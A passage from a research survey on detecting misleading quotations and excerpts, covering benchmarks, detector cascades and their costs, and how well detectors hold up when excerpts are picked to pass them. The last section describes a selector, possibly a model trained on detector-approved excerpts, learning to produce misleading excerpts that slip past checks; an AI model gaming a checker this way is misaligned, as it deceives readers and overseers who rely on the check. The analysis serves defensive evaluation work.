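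*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing for misleading excerpts. It examines whether a news preview, consisting of a headline and an image, gives a different impression from the full article. A model first describes what a reader would conclude from the preview alone, then what a reader would conclude from the article, and finally judges whether the difference is substantial. This is similar to comparing verdicts from a narrow and a wide context.

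Their dataset, MM-Misleading, has 6,000 previews, half of them misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 labelled the previews separately, and the researchers kept only those on which both models agreed. Three people checked the 1,000 previews in the test set, with agreement of at least 0.81 (kappa). The table gives the results for five detectors. OMGuard is the researchers' version of Qwen3-VL-8B, trained to use both descriptions and explain its answer.

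| Detector | Recall (%) | False-alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with reasoning | 71 | 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on labels only | 75 | 7 |
| OMGuard | 88 | 16 |

Training with the two descriptions raised recall by 13 points over training on labels alone but more than doubled the false-alarm rate, so accuracy rose only from 84% to 86%. The balanced test set understates how serious the false alarms would be in practice. If only 50 previews in 1,000 were misleading, OMGuard would correctly flag 44 and wrongly flag 152, a precision of about 22%.

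The scores may also be too high. Dropping previews on which the two labelling models disagreed probably removed many borderline cases. The labels came from the same kind of comparison that OMGuard uses, which may have given it an advantage.

The dataset contains headlines, which journalists write in their own words, rather than excerpts. For misleading previews, it also includes corrected headlines with at most three additional words. A test of excerpts should likewise include a misleading and a fair version for the same article.

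### Half-truths in politics

Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, study political claims that mislead by omission. Their benchmark, PolitiFact-Hidden, has about 15,000 claims, each linked to individual sentences of evidence and to what the claim seems intended to suggest. Their system, TRACER, estimates whether the omitted information would change that suggestion. Adding TRACER to existing fact-checking systems raised the F1 score for "half true" claims by up to 16 points.

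The "half true" rating used by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact covers several faults. The prompt in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) defines a half-true statement as one that is partially accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context. A model could therefore give the right rating because it found a wrong number, without noticing any missing context. Some misleading omissions also fall under "mostly false", which covers statements that contain some truth but ignore critical facts.

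Datasets made from fact-checking articles can also reveal the answer. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) points out that PolitiFact's articles mix facts with the fact-checker's commentary. In that study, removing the commentary from nearly 3,000 articles shortened the text by about 25% for false claims and 14% for half-true ones. A model given the commentary could repeat the fact-checker's reasoning instead of finding the omission itself.

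### Misrepresented science

*Missci* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) collects 184 real cases of false claims, mostly about COVID-19, that rely on a genuine scientific publication. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The study behind it found that chloroquine reduced coronavirus infection, but in cells rather than people, and with a different virus from the one that causes COVID-19. The finding is like an excerpt that seems to support the claim, and the details about the cells and the virus are the qualifiers.

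The cases contain 435 gaps between what a study shows and what the claim says. Annotators described the faulty reasoning behind each gap and assigned it to one of nine types, such as treating two different things as equivalent. The most common type was leaving out critical information. The annotators often disagreed about the type, with an alpha of 0.52. On average, a single annotator found only 72.5% of the gaps in the final version of a case.

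GPT-4's first choice of type was acceptable for 29% to 32% of the gaps, depending on the prompt, compared with 13% for random guessing. It was better at explaining the errors. The researchers read a sample of its explanations and estimated that 67% to 87% described reasoning that could produce the false claim.

GPT-4 is now an old model, so newer ones may do better. But the task was easier than detecting a misleading excerpt, because each prompt stated that the claim was false and supplied the detail that exposed the gap. Every claim in the dataset is false, so it can't measure false alarms. The dataset paraphrases the studies from fact-checking articles, so a detector has no original text to search. A follow-up, *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024), links the faulty reasoning to the publications themselves and could be a useful starting point for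 a test with complete sources.

### Identifying how a message misleads

*RCMN* (Yi, 2026) collects 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had investigated. One post gave accurate figures for changes in US poverty under Donald Trump and Joe Biden. It encouraged readers to credit or blame each president's policies for the changes, but gave too little attention to the pandemic and temporary relief programmes.

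GPT-5.6 Sol extracted evidence from the fact-checking articles, a model proposed labels, and people verified them. About a third of the messages received a second check. The study then gave five models each message and a short description of its setting, but not the evidence behind the labels. Each model had to identify the main way the message misled, or decide that it didn't. The table shows F1 scores for three of the models.

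| How the message misleads | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | 0.647 | 0.586 | 0.480 |
| Fabrication or alteration | 0.634 | 0.521 | 0.587 |
| Unsupported inference | 0.578 | 0.567 | 0.102 |
| Wrong context | 0.508 | 0.350 | 0.523 |
| Omission or selective presentation | 0.463 | 0.276 | 0.394 |
| Wrong attribution | 0.414 | 0.199 | 0.173 |
| Not misleading | 0.393 | 0.179 | 0.031 |
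| Average | 0.520 | 0.383 | 0.333 |

Claude Fable 5, the best of the five models overall, was worse at identifying omission, wrong context and wrong attribution than exaggeration or fabrication. Those first three categories are the most similar to the causes of misleading excerpts. This makes sense because a model can't easily recognise an omission without seeing what is missing.

The models were much better at describing what a reader would conclude from a message. Between 84% and 97% of their descriptions had the same meaning as the reference, but the models often couldn't explain what was wrong with that conclusion. The study doesn't include a second run with the full evidence, which would show how much of this difficulty comes from missing context.

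RCMN is a weak test of false alarms because only 63 of its messages are not misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol's results may also be inflated, because the model helped to prepare the labels it is scored against. It scored 0.966 at recognising when a message was meant to persuade, while no other model scored above 0.614.

### How the datasets compare

No dataset fully provides more than two of the five parts.

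| Dataset | Exact excerpt | Complete source | Excerpt alone supports the claim | Label for the whole source | Matched fair excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC, conflicting class | No | No | No | No | No |
| Korean headline quotations | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| LePhantomCite | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Jaradat and colleagues | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| MM-Misleading | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
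| PolitiFact-Hidden | No | No | No | No | No |
| Missci | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| RCMN | No | No | Partly | No | No |

"Partly" means different things for different benchmarks. LePhantomCite, for example, contains real quotations, but a checker has to find the judgments online, and some are not freely available. MM-Misleading has fair and misleading headlines for the same article, but no excerpts. AVeriTeC and RCMN have labels based on evidence, but that evidence usually comes from outside the document that would be excerpted.

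CiteTrace and NealSmith, which appeared earlier, link claims to complete sources but don't pair them with exact excerpts.

### Why ordinary verification scores say little

A checker can do well on ordinary claim verification even if it cannot detect misleading excerpts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* used a sample of 100 AVeriTeC claims, of which 66 were labeled "refuted" and only six belonged to the conflicting class. A checker that always answered "refuted" would score 66% on this sample, and one that missed all six conflicting claims but judged the rest correctly would score 94%.

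Ullrich and colleagues' system shows a similar gap between overall accuracy and performance on small classes. With GPT-4o, it was 72% accurate on the development set, but its macro-F1 was only 0.46.

Even a dataset with equal numbers of each label may not test for misleading excerpts. In FEVER, a widely used set of claims about Wikipedia content, annotators selected evidence sentences because they settled the claim, so a checker that reads only these sentences can usually reach the right verdict. A checker that always interprets the excerpt correctly but never reads the text around it could score 100% on a dataset of fair excerpts and still miss every misleading one.

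Ordinary verification benchmarks measure a skill that a detector needs, which is understanding single sentences. A checker that misunderstands them will give unreliable verdicts on both the excerpt and the expanded context.

### A direct test

The benchmark proposed here would have all five parts and start with real documents, such as trial reports, court judgments and news articles. Researchers would choose an excerpt and a claim from each document, then ask two groups of people to label the item.

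The first group would read only the excerpt and the claim, and an item would stay in the benchmark if most of them thought the excerpt supported the claim. The second group would read the whole source and decide whether it supported the claim. The groups need to be separate because someone who knows about the difference in age can't judge how the excerpt looks to someone who doesn't. Researchers should keep items on which members of the second group disagree and report results on those items separately, since removing them would make the benchmark too easy.

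Each misleading item should have several fair versions. Changing different parts of the item exposes different shortcuts, as the drug trial example shows.

| What changes | Fair version | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The source | The difference in recovery time remains after the researchers match the groups for age | Judging only the wording of the excerpt and claim |
| The claim | "The treated patients recovered sooner than the others" | Flagging any excerpt with a qualifier nearby |
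| The excerpt and the claim | A sentence about side effects, with a claim about side effects | Flagging every excerpt from a source that contains a qualifier |

When researchers change the source, they also have to change any later sentence that depends on the original result. Otherwise, a conclusion such as "The drug did not shorten recovery" would still make the excerpt misleading.

A detector should get a point only if it flags the misleading item and passes its fair version. Flagging everything would then score zero, and flagging half the items at random would score about 25%.

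The benchmark should record how many sentences and tokens separate the excerpt from the qualifier, and which comes first. Researchers could also vary the position of the same qualifier, putting the sentence about age directly after the excerpt in one version, at the end of the section in another, and in an appendix in a third. The total length would stay almost the same, so a fall in recall would show the effect of the qualifier's position. The sentence might need small changes to remain clear, such as replacing "the difference" with "the difference in recovery time" in the appendix.

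Researchers should report recall separately for missing speakers, governing negations or conditions, nearby qualifiers, distant qualifiers, and one-sided selection. A cue detector might catch most missing speakers but no distant qualifiers, and average recall would hide this difference. Some items will have more than one cause, and the disagreements in Missci suggest that annotators should be able to choose several causes.

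With 100 misleading items for each cause, the margin of error for recall would be at most about 10 percentage points. Adding one fair version of each misleading item would give 500 fair items, enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about 2 points. These margins assume the items are independent, so using several excerpts from the same source would widen the margins.

Benchmarks for one-sided selection need graded labels, not just yes-or-no ones. Researchers could write versions of a review in which four, six, eight or nine of the ten trials found faster recovery, then record how many readers think quoting one positive trial is misleading. A good detector should score the quote as less misleading as the share of positive trials rises.

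Models may have been trained on text that reveals whether a real claim is true, especially if a fact-checker has written about it. Using recent documents and invented names would reduce this problem, and testing models on the claim alone would help identify items they can answer without the source document. The benchmark should also record which sentence the detector cites when it flags an excerpt. A detector might flag the drug trial excerpt because of a harmless sentence about the dose, without detecting the problem with the patients' ages.

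## How do cost and recall trade off?

A benchmark of this kind would measure how many misleading excerpts a detector finds. A designer also needs to know the cost, because having a large model read the whole source for every excerpt is expensive, and cheaper checks are likely to miss more. Without such a benchmark, the worked examples below use invented recall figures, but their token prices are real.

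### What a check costs

The average cost of checking one excerpt has a part for the model and a part for people:

$$C = n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}} + gR$$

Here $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of tokens the model reads over all its calls, $n_{\text{out}}$ is the number it writes, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. $g$ is the share of excerpts the detector flags, and $R$ is the cost of having a person review one flag. Delay also matters if a user is waiting for the answer.

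Prices differ widely between models. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists $0.29 per million input tokens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) gives costs for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that imply about $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The table applies both input prices to 1,000 excerpts, using assumed token counts.

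| Method | Model calls per excerpt | Tokens read per excerpt | Qwen 3.6 27B | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue flags | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Window | 1 | 500 | $0.15 | $5 |
| Search | 11 | 2,300 | $0.67 | $23 |
| Whole source | 1 | 10,000 | $2.90 | $100 |

The search row assumes one call to write the queries and ten to judge the claim, first with the excerpt alone and then with each of nine retrieved passages. It also assumes that ordinary software ranks the passages. Using a language model to search saves little reading. For example, the citation checker in *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5-mini every sentence of the cited paper to pick out at most ten.

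Searching outside the source costs even more. *VEX-Bench* (2026) prices each web search at $0.025, and searches made up about two-thirds of its fact-checking costs.

The tokens a detector writes can cost about as much as the tokens it reads. The claim-verification system in *CoVer* (2026) averaged 5.34 calls, 1,275 tokens read and 271 tokens written per claim, for $0.0059. Written tokens made up nearly half of that cost, based on the prices implied by the paper's figures. A detector can save money by returning only a verdict when it finds that an excerpt is not misleading, but then a person has no quotations to check.

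A small NLI model can read a long source in pieces with very little compute. The one in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has 435 million parameters and needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory. But such models may not be accurate enough. In *HalluScan* (2026), which tests ways to detect false statements by language models, an NLI model had an AUC of 0.584 (guessing gives 0.5). A method that needed five passes through a language model reached 0.688.

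*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports delays of 53 to 81 milliseconds per check for small detectors on an A100 graphics processor, and 60 to 198 milliseconds for one pass through a larger model. Methods that sample several answers take seconds. In one test, running two checks at once took 33% longer than the slower check should have taken alone.

### A worked cascade

Suppose 50 of 1,000 excerpts are misleading, and a window check has a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. It flags 40 of the misleading excerpts and 95 of the 950 fair ones, so its precision is 40/135, or about 30%. If a reviewer paid $40 an hour takes three minutes per flag, reviewing all 135 flags costs $270. Running the window check with GPT-6 Astra costs $5, so human review accounts for nearly all of the expense in this example.

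If only five of the 1,000 were misleading, the same detector would flag four of them and about 100 fair ones, for a precision of 4%.

The designer can reduce human reviews with a cascade, in which a whole-source judge checks the 135 flagged excerpts before any person does. The window check reads 1,000 × 500 tokens, or 0.5 million, and the judge reads 135 × 10,000, or 1.35 million. The total of 1.85 million is less than a fifth of the 10 million needed to judge all 1,000 excerpts against their whole sources.

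Sending the judge fewer excerpts lowers recall. If the judge confirms 90% of the 40 misleading excerpts it receives, it confirms 36, and the cascade's recall is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If its recall were also 0.9 on all 1,000 excerpts, the judge alone would find 45. The cascade misses 14 misleading excerpts, ten that the window check doesn't flag and four that the judge doesn't confirm.

The second stage can't recover misleading excerpts that the first stage fails to flag, so it makes sense to loosen the first threshold. Suppose the window check flags 48 misleading excerpts and 285 fair ones. The cascade then reads 3.83 million tokens, still well under half of the full amount, and its recall rises to about 0.86.

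A discount for repeated text might save as much as the cascade without lowering recall. *Task Cascades for Efficient Unstructured Data Processing* (Shankar, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) reports that providers charge 50% to 90% less for text at the start of a prompt that they have recently processed. To get the discount, the designer can put the source before the excerpt in every prompt. If the 1,000 excerpts come from 100 sources, ten from each, reading every source for every excerpt costs the same as 1.9 million full-price tokens with a 90% discount, which is almost the same as the cascade, and 5.5 million with a 50% discount. This only works when many excerpts share a source and the system checks them close together in time.

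### When either check can raise a flag

The designer could instead flag any excerpt that fails either check. If the judge also has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and the two checks make their errors independently, recall rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98. But the checks also flag 19% of the fair excerpts, or about 180. This saves little reading, since the judge must read the source for all 865 excerpts that the window check passed.

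The figure of 0.98 is probably too high, because an excerpt that is hard for one check is often hard for another. Results from do Rosario and Atef show how much this can matter. They had two models, GPT-6 Astra and Jev, judge 495 claims, each against a supplied document. Jev is a cheap commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. Human annotators had labelled 198 of the claims unsupported. The table is calculated from the paper's counts.

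| Rule for flagging a claim | Unsupported claims flagged | Supported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jev objects | 152 of 198 (77%) | 54 of 297 (18%) |
| Astra objects | 170 of 198 (86%) | 79 of 297 (27%) |
| Either objects | 174 of 198 (88%) | 91 of 297 (31%) |
| Both object | 148 of 198 (75%) | 42 of 297 (14%) |

Adding Jev to Astra raised recall by only two percentage points because the two models missed 24 of the same unsupported claims. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed only six or seven, and the "either" rule would have raised recall by eleven points, to about 97%.

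The last row shows what a cascade would produce if Astra checked only the claims that Jev had flagged. Astra confirmed 148 of Jev's 152 correct flags, so the second stage lost very little recall. But it also confirmed 42 of Jev's 54 false alarms. At that rate, about 74 of the 95 fair excerpts in the worked example would stay flagged, compared with only nine or ten if the errors were independent. Shared errors therefore reduce the recall lost in a second stage, but they also make that stage much less useful for reducing reviews.

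When the qualifier is far from the excerpt, a window check and a whole-source judge should have fewer misses in common than Jev and Astra, because they are given different text while Jev and Astra are given the same text. The window check and the judge may still both miss a qualifier that is nearby but subtle.

### Published cascades

No published cascade seems to have been tested on misleading excerpts. The closest ones check claims against evidence. Unlike the example above, most of these accept the cheap model's confident verdicts, whether for or against the claim, and send only uncertain cases to the expensive model.

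Do Rosario and Atef simulated this cascade using the stored answers of Jev and Astra. It sent about 30% of the claims to Astra.

| System | Cost per 1,000 claims | Balanced accuracy (%) | Unsupported claims passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.05 | 73.3 | 23.2 |
| Cascade | $2.92 | 74.1 | 19.2 |
| Astra | $8.93 | 73.8 | 14.1 |

The cascade cost a third as much as Astra and had about the same balanced accuracy, but it passed more unsupported claims, which the accuracy figure alone doesn't show. Using Jev's confidence to choose which claims to send to Astra also added little. Sending a similar share at random cost $2.81 per 1,000 and gave an accuracy of 73.4%, too close to the cascade's to distinguish with a sample of this size. The authors work for a company that sells claim verification, though they have released their predictions and code.

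A cascade that skipped further checks whenever the excerpt-only verdict was confident would accept many misleading excerpts, as would a window that stops growing once the checker is confident. Basing the cascade's decision on the verdict from the window instead would help only when the missing qualifier is near the excerpt.

Hou and colleagues compared four cascades on ten tasks, including one based on FEVER's claims about Wikipedia. Each cascade had to agree with the large model, Qwen 3.6 27B, on 95% of the items. The table shows the FEVER results.

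| Cascade | Agreement with the large model (%) | Claims settled without it (%) | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | 97.3 | 95.5 | 100 of 100 |
| BARGAIN | 98.9 | 76.2 | 100 of 100 |
| Task Cascade | 97.0 | 50.0 | 1 of 1 |
| ScaleDoc | 95.2 | 28.5 | 61 of 100 |

These percentages overstate the savings. Each system also used the large model to label a sample equal to 10% of the claims, which it needed to set its thresholds. The third column must exclude this sample, since LOTUS could not otherwise have exceeded about 90%. LOTUS settled the most claims without the large model, but it cost more than BARGAIN on this task because of the other work it did. The share of claims sent to the large model also varies with the set-up. In *Kalypso* (2026), LOTUS sent 183 of 1,000 FEVER claims to the large model, about four times the share in Hou and colleagues' test.

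Like overall accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, an agreement target is a poor measure of performance on rare cases. In the worked example, a cascade that passed all 1,000 excerpts would meet a 95% target without finding any misleading ones. Hou and colleagues observed a milder form of this problem on two tasks where they varied the share of positive items. The cascades' F1 scores differed by more than 20 points when positives were rare, but by less than 3 when they were common. The target for a detector should therefore be recall on misleading excerpts.

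Shankar and colleagues' Task Cascade is the closest in design to a window check followed by a full one. Its early stages read only the most relevant parts of a document and may ask an easier question, such as whether a court opinion mentions a lower court. At a target of 90% agreement, it cost 36% less on average than ordinary cascades in large-scale use. But in Hou and colleagues' tests, it cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as using the large model on everything, because a language model first has to devise and test the early stages. This one-time expense matters less as the collection grows. Hou and colleagues' large model was also cheap, which left less to save.

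*SemReuse* (2026) gives the clearest measurement of this trade-off. The system reuses a model's earlier judgements of documents to answer new questions about them. With audits to protect accuracy, recall was 0.994, but cost fell only by a factor of 1.06. Without them, cost fell by a factor of 1.97, but recall dropped to 0.690.

A published saving may also leave out the cost of the check that decides what to escalate. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) measured a 2.19-fold saving on school mathematics questions. Leaving out the cost of verification would have raised the figure to 2.70-fold.

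### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on the harm done by a missed excerpt, $H$, and the cost of a review, $R$. If an excerpt has a probability $q$ of being misleading, and a reviewer would always recognise the problem, a review is worth its cost when

$$qH > R, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{R}{H}.$$

If a review costs $2 and missing a misleading excerpt does $40 of harm, the detector should flag any excerpt with at least a 5% chance of being misleading. If a miss does only $10 of harm, the threshold rises to 20%. A hospital choosing a drug should therefore use a lower threshold than a website settling a trivia question.

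Most detectors produce a score, and treating it as $q$ can be a serious mistake. In one group of claims, Jev's average probability of support was about 5%, but annotators had marked 29% of the claims as supported. The designer needs labelled excerpts to find out how often each range of scores is right.

The designer can also use such a set to compare two settings. Suppose a looser threshold raises the window check's recall from 0.8 to 0.9 and its false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.25. It finds five more misleading excerpts but adds about 148 reviews, which cost $295. Each extra excerpt found costs $59, so the looser setting is worthwhile only if missing one does more than $59 of harm.

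A threshold should be tested on different excerpts from those used to choose it. When Do Rosario and Atef chose and scored a threshold on the same claims, their cascade appeared to reach 75.8% at $1.62 per 1,000 claims, instead of 74.1% at $2.92. Even 495 claims were too few to determine the best threshold. Depending on which claims they used to choose it, the cascade usually sent either 17% or 65% of claims to Astra.

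*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses the same reasoning to choose between a cascade and a single large model, putting a price on both delay and errors. A cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B beat Qwen3 235B alone in most of the scenarios, including some where an error cost $10,000. Llama was less accurate than Qwen3, but it was good at detecting its own errors, which matters most in a first stage.

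### Reporting the results

Recall means little without the false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1. The simplest fair way to compare detectors is to set each one's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and then compare their recall. This can reveal weaknesses that an average over all thresholds hides. In *HalluGuard* (2026), a study of detectors for false statements, two methods had noticeably lower recall at that rate.

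The cost per misleading excerpt found should include the cost of reviews. The table shows this cost for the worked example, using GPT-6 Astra's input price and $2 per review, and assuming independent errors. Both checks have a false-alarm rate of 0.1.

| Arrangement | Misleading excerpts found | Fair excerpts flagged | Total cost | Cost per misleading excerpt found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window, then whole source | 36 | 10 | $110 | $3.00 |
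| Window only | 40 | 95 | $275 | $6.90 |
| Whole source only | 45 | 95 | $380 | $8.40 |
| Either check | 49 | 180 | $551 | $11.20 |

The cascade has the lowest cost per excerpt found, $3.00, but finds the fewest excerpts. That cost would rise to about $6.60 if the judge let through as many false alarms as Astra did. Checking every source in full would find nine more excerpts for another $270, or $30 each, which could be worth paying if a miss is expensive. A report should therefore give the cost of each *additional* excerpt found as well as the average. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) uses a similar measure, the gain in performance divided by the added cost, and found no clear advantage for its cascade on medical questions.

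To test a window check, the designer can run the detector with one, five and twenty sentences on each side of the excerpt, then with the whole source, resetting the threshold each time to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%. Plotting recall against tokens read is more informative than a single result because it shows where extra text stops helping. Recall may even fall as the window grows, because some checkers handle long inputs badly.

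Once a cascade is in use, its own verdicts can't show how much it misses. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested a system in which one model checked another's answers to mathematics questions. The checking model's verdicts implied an error rate of about 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. A stronger checker missed only about 5% of the wrong answers to harder questions, but it rejected 46% of all answers when 39% were wrong, which removed much of the saving.

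The only remedy is to have people read some of the excerpts that the cascade passed, along with their sources. In the worked example, about 950 excerpts pass, and 14 of them are misleading. A random sample of 300 would contain about four of those 14, which is enough to reveal a severe failure but too few to measure recall precisely.

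## Do the detectors still work when excerpts are chosen to pass them?

The recall figures so far rest on the assumption that excerpts mislead by accident. The scientists who made the citation errors that Huang and colleagues studied were presumably careless or mistaken, and weren't trying to get past a program. But a person or model may choose an excerpt to get a claim accepted. For example, a drug company might search its trial report for a sentence that a hospital's system will accept as evidence that the drug speeds recovery. The *selector* is whoever or whatever picks the excerpt.

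Excerpts can be selected to pass a detector even when nobody intends to mislead. Suppose a pipeline's search program responds to each rejection by sending the checker another excerpt, and stops when one passes. If the source contains no fair support for the claim, the search will either fail or end when the checker approves an excerpt by mistake. Training can have a similar effect. If developers train a model on excerpts that a detector approved, some will have been approved by mistake, and the model may learn to produce more like them.

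### One miss is enough

Suppose the trial report doesn't support the claim, but 20 of its sentences seem to when read alone. A detector with a recall of 0.9 catches each one with probability 0.9. If the detections are independent, the chance that at least one excerpt passes is

$$1-0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

The detector still catches 18 of the 20 candidates on average, which matches its stated recall. But the selector needs only one excerpt to pass. To keep the chance of missing at least one of the 20 to 10%, the detector would need a recall of about 99.5%.

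Detections are unlikely to be independent when the excerpts come from one source. All 20 might depend on the same qualifier, such as the sentence about age. A detector that finds this sentence could reject all 20, and one that misses it would approve them all. In that extreme case, trying 20 excerpts gives the selector no advantage over trying one.

Detections of misleading excerpts from the same source are probably neither fully independent nor fully correlated. For example, the detector's recall might be 0.99 on half of all sources and 0.81 on the other half, with independent detections within each source. The average recall is still 0.9, but the chance that at least one of 20 misleading excerpts passes is 18% for an easy source and 99% for a hard one.

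| How detections are related | Average recall | Chance that at least one of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9 | 88% |
| Half the sources easy, half hard | 0.9 | 58% |
| All caught or all missed | 0.9 | 10% |

The protection in the last row disappears if the selector can choose among sources. Twenty excerpts from 20 unrelated reports depend on 20 different qualifiers, so the chance goes back up to 88%.

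A benchmark could measure this directly. For each claim that the source doesn't support, a model would get a fixed number of attempts to choose an excerpt that passes the detector. Researchers would then report the share of claims for which the model succeeded at least once.

### How much a genuine source offers a selector

A short source may not contain 20 suitable sentences, or even one. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) used multiple-choice reading exams to measure how often one genuine sentence can lead a reader to a wrong answer. For each answer, right or wrong, a program picked the sentence from the passage that would most raise a judging model's probability for that answer. Some versions of the program tried every sentence on the judging model, while others learned to predict its response.

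People then answered 100 of the questions from the selected sentence alone. On an exam with four options per question, they chose the program's wrong answer 15.8% of the time with no sentence and 31.1% of the time with a sentence from the best program. With sentences that people had picked for the same purpose, the rate was 30.4%.

Selecting the excerpts therefore nearly doubled the rate of the intended error, but it failed in about seven cases out of ten, even though teachers had written the wrong answers to be plausible. A given source may contain no convincing excerpt for many false claims. However, these passages averaged only about 18 sentences, and a long report would offer far more excerpts to choose from.

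The judging models could be easier to mislead. In one example from a short dialogue, three programs each found a sentence that raised the judge's confidence in a different answer above 99%, although only one answer was right. This is one example with a 2019 model, so it doesn't show how often a current checker would fail this way.

Selected sentences worked best on the model the program had targeted, and similar models responded to similar sentences, so a second checker from the same family would add less protection than an unrelated one. On the four-option exam, programs that learned to predict the judge persuaded people more often than programs that tried every sentence on that judge. Perez and colleagues suggest that trying every sentence sometimes found one that swayed the model but that a person would not accept as evidence. People who audit approved excerpts might catch some of these.

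### What each detector depends on

A window check works only if the qualifier is near the excerpt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it catches 98% of misleading excerpts when the qualifier is nearby and 10% when it is distant. If 91% of accidental cases have a nearby qualifier, the check catches about 90% of accidental cases overall. But someone who chooses an excerpt with a distant qualifier has only a 10% chance of being caught, so they don't need repeated attempts to benefit. The same shift can happen with any detector that does well on common cases and badly on rare ones.

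A cue list can detect a qualifier only if a phrase on the list marks it. Unmarked qualifiers were rare in the medical records used to test NegEx, because doctors have no reason to avoid stock phrases. In excerpts chosen to pass the detector, most qualifiers could be unmarked.

Search works only if one of the queries retrieves the qualifier. Contradictions were hard to find in the TREC BioGen evaluation even though nobody had tried to hide them. A selector who only quotes a source can't change how its qualifiers are worded, but one who also wrote the source could word them in ways that queries are less likely to match.

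A judge that reads the whole source doesn't depend on distance, cues or queries, so a selector has less to exploit. But it can still miss the qualifier or give it too little weight. The judges in *Cherry-pick Override* often chose one side even when given short statements of evidence for both. Such errors are hard to predict from the text, but a selector can find them by trying enough excerpts.

Running several detectors helps, because an excerpt then has to get past all of them. But the combination's average recall overstates how well it catches excerpts chosen to pass, since a selector will favour those that every detector misses. In the test by Do Rosario and Atef, 24 of 198 unsupported claims got past both models. That is a miss rate of about one in eight if the claims are accidental, but a selector could submit only claims like those 24.

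### True statements in a misleading order

A selector can also mislead by combining several accurate statements that would each pass a check on their own. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark for this kind of deception. In the paper's example, Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and she later goes out with John. A false version reports the same events but puts Amy going out with John first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

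They started with 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary texts. The sources averaged about 4,200 words. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new account from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time as though it happened next. The degree of shuffling is the share of event pairs in the wrong order:

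$$D=\frac{\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of events. Five events make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives $D = 0.1$. Each summary has four false versions, from the easiest to detect ($D$ between 0.80 and 0.90) to the hardest (0.05 to 0.15). In a sample of 200 false versions, annotators found the events unchanged in at least 98% at each level and the overall meaning altered in at least 96%.

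The researchers tested language models that compared the whole account with the whole source, and fine-grained checkers that split the account into sentences or small facts. The table gives each checker's AUC for telling truthful accounts from false ones (guessing gives 50%).

| Checker | Easiest (%) | Hardest (%) | Average over four levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
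| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole text | 61.1 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| FactScore with GPT-4o-mini, fact by fact | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FactScore did no better than guessing, as one would expect, because it checks each fact separately and every fact is true. Whole-text reading did better but still confused many false accounts with truthful ones.

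DoveScore is the researchers' remedy. It separates events from facts that have no place in a sequence, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", and checks each against the source. Then it compares the order of the correct events in the account with their order in the source. The score is

$$\alpha\,S_E\,(1-D)+(1-\alpha)\,S_D,$$

where $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and other facts that are correct, $\alpha$ is the share of all facts that are events, and $D$ now covers only the correct events. Take an account with eight events and two other facts, all correct, and 30% of the event pairs in the wrong order. DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76, while a fact-by-fact check gives it a perfect 1.

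With the same underlying model, DoveScore scored 14.8 points higher than FactScore. But it scored only one point higher than a single prompt that compared the whole texts, and it did slightly worse than the prompt on the hardest accounts. The formula may explain this, because when $D$ is 0.1, the penalty in the example above is only 0.08, and a few mistakes in checking or sorting the events could hide it. Zheng and colleagues say the sorting step most needs further work.

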